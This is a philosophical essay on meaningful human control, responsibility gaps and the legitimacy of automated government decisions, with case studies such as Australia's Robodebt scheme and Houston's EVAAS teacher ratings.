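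A benefits system that retrained itself every night on the latest fraud investigations could go wrong in this way. Suppose it begins to stop claims from people with two part-time jobs. The vendor supplied a sound learning method, the manager ran it as the documentation advised, and the caseworker saw only the word "stopped". None of them chose the new pattern or could have foreseen it.

Many public systems follow explicit rules. Matthias contrasts such systems, which people can inspect and correct, with learning networks. The Polish job centres' software was rule-based, so any official with the scoring table could work out why someone got almost no help. When nobody answers for such a result, the organisation is at fault rather than the technology.

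Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also separates the question of whether anyone is responsible for a harm from the question of whether we know who it is. With so many people buying, building and running a benefits system, claimants probably run into the second problem far more often. (Veluwenkamp's later *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes giving it a name of its own, the epistemic responsibility gap.)

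Matthias did not conclude that people should stop using learning machines, which he thought societies could no longer do without. He wanted morality and law to adapt. The stronger conclusion comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. He considers three candidates for responsibility:

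- The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and they couldn't predict what the aircraft would choose after learning from experience.
- The officer who sent the aircraft didn't control its choice of target.
- The machine itself can't be responsible, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer.

Sparrow compares the aircraft to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be fully responsible for what they do. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He considers this the least respect an army owes its enemies, and believes grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

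The duty Sparrow describes applies fairly well to benefits. The stakes are usually lower, but a state surely owes its own citizens as much accountability as an army owes its enemies. Sparrow's robot example fits less well, since a fraud classifier has no reasons of its own for stopping a claim. Most benefits software is closer to artillery that sometimes lands off target, and Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires a merely unpredictable weapon like this is responsible for the people it kills.

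### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

One way to prevent responsibility gaps is to design systems so that somebody always has the right kind of control. This kind of control is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

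They start from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a responsible person has *guidance control* over what she does. First, the process that leads her to act must respond to reasons, so that in a fair range of circumstances a strong reason against the action would have stopped her. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors while somebody outside needs help fails this condition, because he sees the reason to go out but can't act on it. Second, the process must be her own, which it isn't if she has been brainwashed. Roughly, she must see that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her accordingly, for example with blame.

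When people act through a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process that leads to the action. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's conditions accordingly:

- *Tracking*: the decision-making system, which includes people as well as software, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects.

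Tracking depends on what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud detection system could be right about most claims for an equally bad reason, for example if the dishonest claimants in its training data mostly lived in one district. It would then wrongly flag an honest claimant who moved there.

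If the system stops payments to a woman who is entitled to them, tracking may have failed in one of two ways. The software may have got a fact wrong, for example by reading her monthly pay as weekly. Or it may have had the facts right but ignored a reason that matters to the people behind the rules, such as that she missed an interview because she was in hospital. One mistake doesn't prove that tracking has failed, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for reasonable reliability and let the threshold vary with the purpose. But half of all stops in the invented agency are wrong, which seems too unreliable for any purpose.

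Tracing can fail even if everybody is competent and means well. Suppose the vendor's data scientist knows that the model handles irregular pay badly, but assumes that the agency checks those claims. The agency's manager knows that she will have to answer for benefits that are wrongly stopped, but believes that the model can handle any kind of pay. Understanding of the model and a sense of responsibility for it are then split between two people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers and the commanders of a weapon, and count it as a responsibility gap. An afternoon's training for the manager might close the gap in the benefits agency.

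A person may satisfy the tracing condition because of something she did or failed to do long before the harm. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash she could no longer avoid, because she chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who can't override a collision-avoidance system in an emergency may be responsible because he failed to check beforehand whether he could do his duty with the cockpit's controls. A manager who never asked whether her staff could release a stopped claim made a similar mistake.

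### A system that nobody can stop

Neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires that people be able to stop a system. For example, a ministry might write the rules for a simple allowance into software, with exceptions for illness and bereavement, and test it thoroughly. The software appears to satisfy tracking because it responds to the right facts and reasons in every situation the testers tried. The head of the programme satisfies tracing by understanding how the software works and publicly accepting responsibility for every decision. But if the software runs for a month at a time and nobody can halt it or change a payment during a run, it is not controllable at all during that month in the sense that ISO/IEC define.

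Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control something from far away and long beforehand. They are replying to some critics of autonomous weapons, who insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, also holds that people can have meaningful control without operational control, but cites a stricter standard from the weapons debate that requires "a potential for timely intervention".

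People can do without the power to override only if the ministry can foresee every reason that might matter during the month. If a flood cuts off a town, or a court strikes down one of the rules, the relevant human reasons change but the sealed software doesn't. Tracking concerns what a system would do in such circumstances, so the software was not tracking very well even before the flood. Somebody with the power to step in would have made the combination of people and software more responsive to reasons. In most real programmes, then, an override is one way to satisfy the tracking condition, and it matters more when the designers can foresee less.

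But even if the designers foresee everything that is reasonably foreseeable, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account still falls slightly short of controllability. Suppose a scanner smudges one payslip, and the software stops that woman's allowance. The head of the programme can explain the error, apologise and take the blame, but he can't pay her until the month is over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can fairly say that they set out to describe the control that responsibility requires, and that a ministry may have other reasons to want more. Their account of responsibility may be complete, but it leaves out part of controllability because it doesn't ensure that someone can change the decision.

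A person can have meaningful human control over a system and still use it to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage has it under control, and is to blame because of that control. The same would be true of a minister who saved money with software that he knew would stop thousands of eligible claims.

### Which reasons, and whose

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons these are, and mention designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as well as operators. This is awkward in a benefits agency, where the legislature may want to pay everyone who is entitled and a manager may want to meet a savings target. Kozlovski adds that even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not favour a single option. For example, there may be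 no common scale for weighing prompt payment against the protection of public money.

Veluwenkamp's criticism is about which kind of reason a system tracks. A *motivating* reason is what moves somebody to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Suppose a manager wants to stop a claim because she wrongly believes the claimant has a second job. Software that tracks her motivating reasons will stop the claim, while software that tracks normative reasons will pay it.

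Other writers on meaningful human control have mostly focused on intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the account gets its plausibility from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which concern normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because he can't act on the good reasons he has to stop.

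This correction makes it harder to use tracking to find out who is responsible. Some normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they are reasons for anybody, and classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are like this. If the claimant's hardship is a reason for the manager to pay him, it is equally a reason for the vendor and the minister, so the software's response to it doesn't single out any of them. Veluwenkamp says we could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, go back to motivating reasons, or use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. He thinks the last option is the most plausible.

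The difficulty may be milder in public agencies than in ethical theory, because the law often gives one official the sole duty to decide a claim. Still, if Veluwenkamp is right, a person who understood the system and her own role in it can answer for a wrong stop even if she couldn't have intervened.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. On their view, some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the harm possible are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a gap is contradictory. A gap would be a case in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there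 can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so there must be someone who can be blamed.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think that a misleading comparison makes responsibility gaps seem more common than they are. Sparrow remarks that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge, which suggests that just as much blame must be due when a machine does it. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks that blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

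A defender of responsibility gaps can avoid the contradiction by complaining instead that the agency arranged things so that nobody would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can answer that the people who made this arrangement are then indirectly to blame, so there is no gap. The disagreement is then largely about words, since both sides think it was wrong to set the system up that way.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about *control gaps*. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. In practice, they look at whether the agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment she sets off, even if she gets home without hitting anyone. Likewise, software that misreads weekly pay has a control gap before the first weekly-paid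 claimant applies, so an auditor could find the gap before the software does any harm.

The people who build, run and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to do so: trying to turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, giving human operators meaningful control, adding safety barriers, or restricting where and how people use it. For instance, an agency could cap the number of claims its software may stop in a day, or not use the software on claimants in hospital. Both measures would reduce the risk without giving any caseworker the power to override a decision.

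### Can people answer for what they did not control?

The premise that a person must control an outcome to answer for it has obvious counterexamples. People answer for harms they negligently failed to prevent, and ministers resign over mistakes made by officials they have never met. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could sign a moral "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A benefits agency could ask its chief executive to do the same for an automated system it uses.

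Sparrow worried that blaming the commanding officer would be unfair because it punishes people for what they can't control. If the chief executive signs freely and is paid for the risk, blaming her is less unfair, but her signature doesn't make wrong stops less likely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is meant both to identify someone to blame for bad outcomes and to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent them.

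A better reply separates the things that a harmed person might be owed. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) criticises attempts to reduce the problem to one dimension, and the three-premise argument is one such attempt. If answering for a decision means deserving blame for it, control is necessary, but it is doubtful that everyone who suffers harm is owed someone to blame. Matthias describes a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. An agency could treat unforeseeable errors in the same way and compensate people automatically. For some victims, compensation would not be enough. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what has happened to them, and gives an important role to attitudes such as resentment, which usually need a target.

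If answering for a decision means explaining it and putting it right, the agency seems to owe this to everyone it has wronged. An official can do both without having controlled the original decision, as long as she has enough information to find out what happened and enough power to change the result now. The argument therefore gives most support to control after the decision, which a system that runs sealed for a month doesn't allow.

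### Do the people in charge ever lose control?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that some systems create a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control over them. That claim rests on the assumption that commanders have no control over whether their autonomous weapons do harm, which Himmelreich argues is false. He also begins a more general defence of the idea that superiors can be responsible. Similarly, a benefits manager may not choose which claims the software stops, but she can choose whether to use it, which claims to run it on, and what threshold to set.

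Matthias wrote that a statistical fact about how well a machine usually performs is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But knowing the error rate does seem to help. A manager who knows that her software will wrongly stop about 400 claims can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know which 400. She controls whether people face that risk, and she can be held responsible for imposing it.

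Matthias's reply works better for failures that nobody could have predicted and for managers who have no power to switch the software off, although in the second case a minister or senior official usually has that power. Real responsibility gaps are therefore probably rare among the systems that public bodies use to make decisions about people. Cases in which the responsible person is hard to identify, or does not want to be identified, are likely much more common.

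### Are some gaps worth having?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that even real responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome because some moral choices are tragic, meaning that every option involves a serious wrong or loss. For example, an official with one place in a shelter and two families who need it will have to live with turning one of them away. People often cope with such choices by handing them to somebody else, who then carries the burden. According to Danaher, delegating them to machines can be less burdensome, but only if people accept that some of the resulting gaps are good.

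Danaher's argument is humane and may be right about the shelter, but it doesn't extend to most wrongly stopped payments, which involve no tragic choice. When a woman asks for money she is entitled to, the right decision is to pay her. Even in the shelter case, the family turned away could accept that nobody should feel guilty and still want to know how the choice was made and whether the machine had their details right. Somebody also decided to let a machine choose, and perhaps decided how many places the shelter would have. Danaher's argument doesn't excuse those people from answering questions about their decisions.

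### Moral crumple zones

An agency that worries about responsibility gaps may be tempted to hold the nearest employee responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the human operator takes the blame, although she had little real control over the system. This protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it at her expense.

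In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Kozlovski lists those who might have been responsible, including the designers, the software engineers, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, Uber and the safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not a pure case of a crumple zone. But her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and people are known to be bad at that kind of watching. Kozlovski argues that designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough to satisfy tracing, because the driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it feasible for her to act.

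Benefits agencies can create moral crumple zones, where people take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, through ordinary paperwork. For example, a team might have 100 hours to review 800 stopped claims, although a careful check takes half an hour. Each caseworker then has seven and a half minutes per claim before she signs. If a wrongly stopped claimant is evicted, an inquiry will find the caseworker's signature on the file. Formally, she had control over the decision, because the stop could not remain in force without her approval.

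Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably excuse her. They argue that when bad management obstructs people's work, the managers are indirectly to blame for the resulting mistakes. Sparrow raises a similar doubt about fighter pilots who must rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. A pilot makes the final decision to fire, but if he fired because the computer misidentified the target, it is unclear that he should take the blame.

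Adding a nominal overseer can therefore be worse than leaving no one responsible. When nobody is responsible for a wrong stop, everyone can at least see that something is missing, and the agency may come under pressure to repair the system. Once an overseer has signed the file, the agency can name her to the newspapers and has less reason to look further. Such cases will be fairly common, because overseers miss many errors even when they try hard. Before adding an overseer, the agency should ask what she could do about a wrong stop with the time, information and authority she will have. If she could do very little, claimants will be able to blame her but will still have nowhere to turn for help.

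Overseers can still deserve blame. Expecting to answer for a decision tends to reduce automation bias, so excusing every overseer could make oversight worse. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues sensibly propose that responsibility should be in proportion to ability and authority. A caseworker deserves some blame if she had the payslip on her screen, a working release button and half an hour to spare, but signed without looking. A colleague who had seven and a half minutes and no payslip deserves little or none. The agency could make it easier to tell them apart by recording, next to each signature, how long the caseworker had and which documents she could see.

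## Human control and the standing to decide about people

A benefits officer retires, then returns to the office and decides forty claims. She decides them all correctly and impartially, and would gladly answer for each one. Her decisions still don't count, because she no longer has the authority to make them. Critics of automated decision systems sometimes make a similar objection. An agency's software could be accurate and fair, with a named official responsible for its errors, and a claimant could still ask what gives anyone the right to decide about her in this way. Whether human control resolves this objection depends on where that right comes from and who has the control.

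### What people mistake for legitimacy

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with something else. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. On their view, legitimacy is about who holds power.

Some writers treat a system as legitimate if the public believes that it is. Others look to fairness, accuracy or efficiency, which describe how somebody uses power. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that agencies have their powers partly because of their officials' expertise, so an agency that doesn't understand its own software has weakened its claim to those powers. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that expertise, too, only helps people use power well.

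They illustrate the point with two friends, one a gifted investor and the other an impulsive spender. The investor would make better financial decisions for her friend than the friend does, but this doesn't entitle her to take over the friend's bank account.

The example is convincing, but the benefits case is harder. The friend has a right to manage her own money, but a claimant has no right to decide her own claim, so somebody else must. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think that legitimacy depends on achieving the right ends better than the available alternatives would. If they are right, evidence that software decides more accurately and fairly than officials strongly supports letting it decide. Stone and Mittelstadt can answer that when somebody has to decide for everyone, everyone has an equal claim to a say in who that is.

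Illegitimate power can still be worth using. Apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but Stone and Mittelstadt accept that it had good reason to enforce its law against murder. So even if a benefits system lacks legitimacy, switching it off immediately could be wrong.

### Power that moves to the vendor

Most public agencies get their authority from statute, and Stone and Mittelstadt don't ask them to justify it again whenever they buy software. Their concern is automation that gives power to somebody new or changes the power officials had. COMPAS, for example, gave its developer, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Himmelreich has objected that AI creates no new need for legitimation when an already coercive institution uses it. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the need arises because defendants are now also subject to the choices of a company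 that nobody authorised, whether or not the amount of coercion has changed.

The invented agency's software stops 800 claims, rather than 300 or 2,000, because of where its threshold is set. If the vendor's data scientist set it, she made a policy decision that parliament had left to the agency. The agency keeps that power when its managers understand the threshold, choose it and can change it, but gives it away when the contract leaves the threshold to the vendor, however well the vendor uses it. Controllability can therefore affect legitimacy even before anyone overrides a decision.

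### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three theories of what makes power legitimate. The simplest is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. Claimants often don't know how the software works, or even that an agency uses it, and someone with no other income can't reasonably refuse. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate low-stakes systems at best.

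Stone and Mittelstadt next consider public reason, an idea they take from John Rawls. Rawls held that power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Anyone defending those essentials must give reasons that people of different religions and moral outlooks can share. Such reasons can support equality before the law, but they probably can't settle how many eligible claimants an agency may wrongly stop to catch one ineligible claim. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may settle more questions within a fairly uniform group, such as a profession.

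Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Citizens needn't vote on thresholds. Legislatures and regulators already decide who may sell insurance and forbid insurers to discriminate, but let insurers set individual premiums. Real democracies never achieve equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

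Democratic authorisation requires control from above, but it doesn't require that a claimant or a caseworker be able to change a decision. Citizens can withdraw or revise the authority they have given only if somebody can correct the system or shut it down on their behalf. Suppose parliament changes the income rule from June, but the agency can't get its software altered until December. For six months, the software applies a rule that parliament has abolished.

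### Reasons that citizens can follow

The philosopher John Danaher later defended some responsibility gaps, but *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) warns about algocracy, his term for government in which algorithms organise and constrain how people make decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it. Algorithms increasingly decide on grounds that people can't follow, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even when the results are good. Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument against rule by the wise, which holds that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them.

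The demand for understanding is too strong if it requires every citizen to understand every decision. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) adds that governments often give no reasons at all, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq thinks software may even do better in this respect, because its designers had reasons for choosing its data and its target, and those reasons are hard to rewrite afterwards.

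A more modest demand is consistent with these examples. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, draws on the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions ask officials for reasons because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. Other people can check a stated reason. Under this more modest demand, public power is answerable if an official can tell the claimant why she lost, in terms she can dispute, and can change the decision if the reason is false.

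Software that applies published rules can easily meet the first half of this demand and still fail the second. In one case from the chapter, an assessor visited a disabled person to help determine whether the state would provide a caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. Anyone could follow that reasoning and see that it was absurd, but the form gave the assessor no way to take into account what they could see.

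Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit rulings has the opposite weakness. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that processes the hearing transcript and evidence and recommends a decision, which a human referee then signs or revises. The plan is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant gets reasons from an official who can change them, but a referee could hardly read a long transcript in five minutes, so she may sign reasons she couldn't defend. The department will investigate when she disagrees with the tool, which might improve the tool but might also lead her to agree with it more often.

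Danaher considered human review as a remedy but doubted that reviewers could keep up with increasingly complex systems. If reviewers can keep up, officials may have control under his argument, as long as citizens can hold those officials to account. A caseworker with the payslip, a release button and enough time would largely meet these conditions.

### Freedom from power that nobody below can check

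In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is free only if nobody is able to interfere in their choices at will. On his account, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master's good mood lasts. Pettit calls this unchecked power to interfere *domination*.

An agency that can stop a woman's rent money clearly has power over her choices. If she can't check that power, the agency dominates her, even if it never wrongly stops her claim. (The software itself can't dominate anyone, since it has no will of its own, but the people who run it do.)

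Letting a caseworker override the software may not make claimants freer. Suppose the caseworker is kind and releases money to people who strike her as honest. Claimants will learn to be cheerful and grateful around her. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and these claimants can't. A published rule that software applies to everyone in the same way might leave them freer than her kindness does.

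In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state can govern without dominating its citizens, even though none of them can veto the tax laws, if they share equally in controlling it and can challenge it individually. Someone who loses can then see the result as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. So a claimant must be able to force an independent review of her claim without having to please anyone, and she must share control over the rules with other citizens. She doesn't need the power to decide the claim herself.

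Huq doubts that individual rights do much to redistribute power. Scattered people who depend on the state are unlikely to use such rights together effectively, and half a century of procedural rights for American defendants suggests that the state finds other ways to exert pressure. Huq would rather break up concentrations of power directly. This is a serious objection to any safeguard that each claimant has to use alone, but less so if a union or legal aid service can act for many people at once.

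### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. The vendor kept the formula secret, and the district didn't verify the scores. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) reports that the scores were the district's sole basis for "exiting" teachers. The district also refused to correct clerical and coding errors, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which would have changed every other teacher's report.

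Rubel and colleagues judge such systems by a *reasonable endorsement test*. An action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse, either because the principles agree with her own values or because they are fair terms of cooperation. The test draws on Kant, Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who all tie respect for people to principles they could accept. Four factors matter:

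- *Reliability*: the system should be consistently accurate. The court that heard the Houston teachers' case spoke of the scores' "house-of-cards fragility".
- *Responsibility*: people should answer only for what they can and should control. The American Statistical Association reports that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers.
- *Stakes*: a weak system may be acceptable for private feedback but not for dismissals.
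- *Relative burden*: the system shouldn't burden some people arbitrarily or add to an existing disadvantage. In Ohio, average EVAAS scores were two and a half times higher in districts with a median family income above $35,000 than in poorer ones.

Houston does badly on all four. But none of them covers control, so a more reliable program might pass even if the district still refused to correct the program's errors.

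The test itself can rule out that refusal. A teacher could not reasonably endorse a principle that lets her employer dismiss her on a score it knows to be wrong because a correction would be expensive and would alter other people's scores. If correcting one score changes the others, the others were also wrong. A new analysis costs money, but little compared with the loss of a career. The test therefore supports a power to correct errors, though it would allow an official to hold that power.

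Pettit's argument supports giving some control to the teachers, who couldn't find the errors in a secret calculation or make the district fix them. Their union gave them some power by suing. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim proceed, and the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme compared the annual income in a person's tax record with the income she had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If she didn't supply better evidence, it spread her annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000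 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, which reported in 2023, investigated how this could go on for so long. There was no shortage of checks:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Compliance officers | They had previously looked into discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for records. The scheme left most of this work to recipients. |
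| Recipients' replies | People had to disprove debts that were sometimes years old, often without payslips. Early letters left out the helpline number. |
| Government lawyers | They warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. |
| The Ombudsman | A 2017 report criticised how the scheme treated people but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. |
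| The appeals tribunal | Some members ruled from 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings in those cases and carried on with everyone else. |
| The courts | No case produced a ruling against averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato. |

Robodebt was fully controllable in the engineers' sense, since officials could have stopped it at any time. Anyone who knew about the income averaging could follow the arithmetic. But the people who held most of the control wanted the savings, and parliament had authorised them to recover only debts that people actually owed.

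Recipients could win at the tribunal, but each win applied only to their own case. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. The government could have appealed to a higher level, where a loss would have been public, but it didn't. The tribunal could therefore override individual decisions, but this never led to a correction of the method. One remedy would be a rule that suspends a method for everybody once a tribunal has rejected it, unless the government appeals and wins. A single recipient's challenge could then protect people who never found a lawyer.

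### A claim to be judged by a person

Some people would object to software as a judge even if they had every means of challenging it. Susienka, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, argues that when a decision affects the core of someone's life, such as a life sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment, respect requires that a person who appreciates the stakes make and communicate it. In this view, leaving such decisions to machines fails to show that respect because machines don't bear the moral weight of what they decide. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly object to the argument that machines should decide because people decide badly. They say that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations.

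Huq disputes the link between dignity and human judges. Dignity is a vague idea (a 2011 survey found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone), and appearing before a human official can be humiliating. A claimant has to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who may deal with her in minutes or simply dislike her, so she might well prefer a machine. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is partly habit, and that our children may not share it.

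Huq is probably right about many routine decisions. Hardly anyone feels degraded when a machine calculates a parking fine. An official also doesn't show respect merely by being present, for example when a caseworker has seven and a half minutes for a claimant and never looks up. The dignity argument is more plausible as a claim that people are owed consideration. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have a duty to give consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty.

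But it is unclear whether consideration has to come from a human being, since a language model can now read a claimant's whole letter and respond to every point in it, perhaps more thoroughly than a tired official. Susienka's best answer is that people have a responsibility for one another, which they neglect if they leave life-altering decisions to machines. This gives people who share the conviction a reason to want a human judge even if the machine is more thorough, but others may find the argument weak once software responds well to claimants.

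If the argument succeeds, the person in control must actually consider the case before a decision takes effect. The power to switch the system off would not be enough, since someone with that power might never look at the case. The person in control could be an official, and the claimant needn't have any control herself.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

Governments have endorsed the idea of a right to a human decision, but philosophers have not yet agreed on what justifies it. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version, and Article 22 of the EU's data protection law is the best-known example. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 version would let people opt out of automated systems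 in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate".

Huq begins with the sort of case that makes the right attractive. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person took the trouble to look. Huq has several reasons for not building a general right on such cases:

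- Human review can make decisions worse overall. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges nearly doubled in some places.
- The wrong people may appeal. Alongside the Catherine Taylors there will be undeserving applicants, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, and the people with money and know-how are the most likely to use the right.
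- Many laws list the facts that count, so a claimant's other reasons make no difference to the result.
- If a system ignores something important, the agency should improve the system for everyone rather than repair one case at a time.

Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court and covering due process, privacy and equality. Huq also argues that agencies should not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision requires moral judgment. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees that this right has failed to safeguard accuracy or protect dignity, and wants the law to support human agency in other ways.

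The best reply to Huq is that accepting some risk of error doesn't justify leaving a known error uncorrected. Huq says the main question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case, and compares this with criminal trials, where we accept that some convictions will be wrong. But we accept this risk because we don't know which convictions are wrong. Once a prisoner has proved his innocence, a low overall rate of wrongful convictions is no reason to keep him in prison. Likewise, when Taylor can show that the record belongs to somebody else, an agency that leaves the refusal in place is knowingly wronging her, as Houston did when it knowingly left errors in its teachers' scores.

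This reply supports a narrower right than the one Huq rejects. Under this right, an agency must let people present proof of a mistake, and someone there must have the power and the duty to act on it. This would cause fewer new errors than a general review, because a document distinguishes a Catherine from an Elizabeth better than an official's impression does, though some documents will be forged. Huq's own proposal also depends on human control, because a court can order an agency to recalibrate its software only if somebody is able to do it.

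### Does it matter what people think is fair?

Public opinion seems to favour having a person involved. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about an imaginary city looking for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, AI screened reported properties and a civil servant decided whether to send the owner a warning, while in the other, AI decided alone. The researchers also varied whether the system used rules or probabilities, and whether its data came from public registers or sources such as doorbell cameras.

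Participants rated the arrangement with a civil servant higher than AI alone on ability, benevolence and integrity, and rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Ability and integrity, rather than benevolence, appeared to explain the difference in perceived fairness. Even with the civil servant, the average score for benevolence was −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for AI alone. Two earlier studies had found no significant difference between the arrangements, perhaps because the person in those studies only supervised the AI.

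Yurrita and colleagues measured how people reacted to a description. Participants read that a civil servant would use her own judgment, but they couldn't know whether she would have the time or the evidence to do so. A city whose civil servant approved every warning in ten seconds could publish the same description and might get the same ratings. Participants who agreed with the city's rental policy also rated the decision-maker's integrity slightly higher, although agreeing with a policy is not evidence that the people enforcing it are honest.

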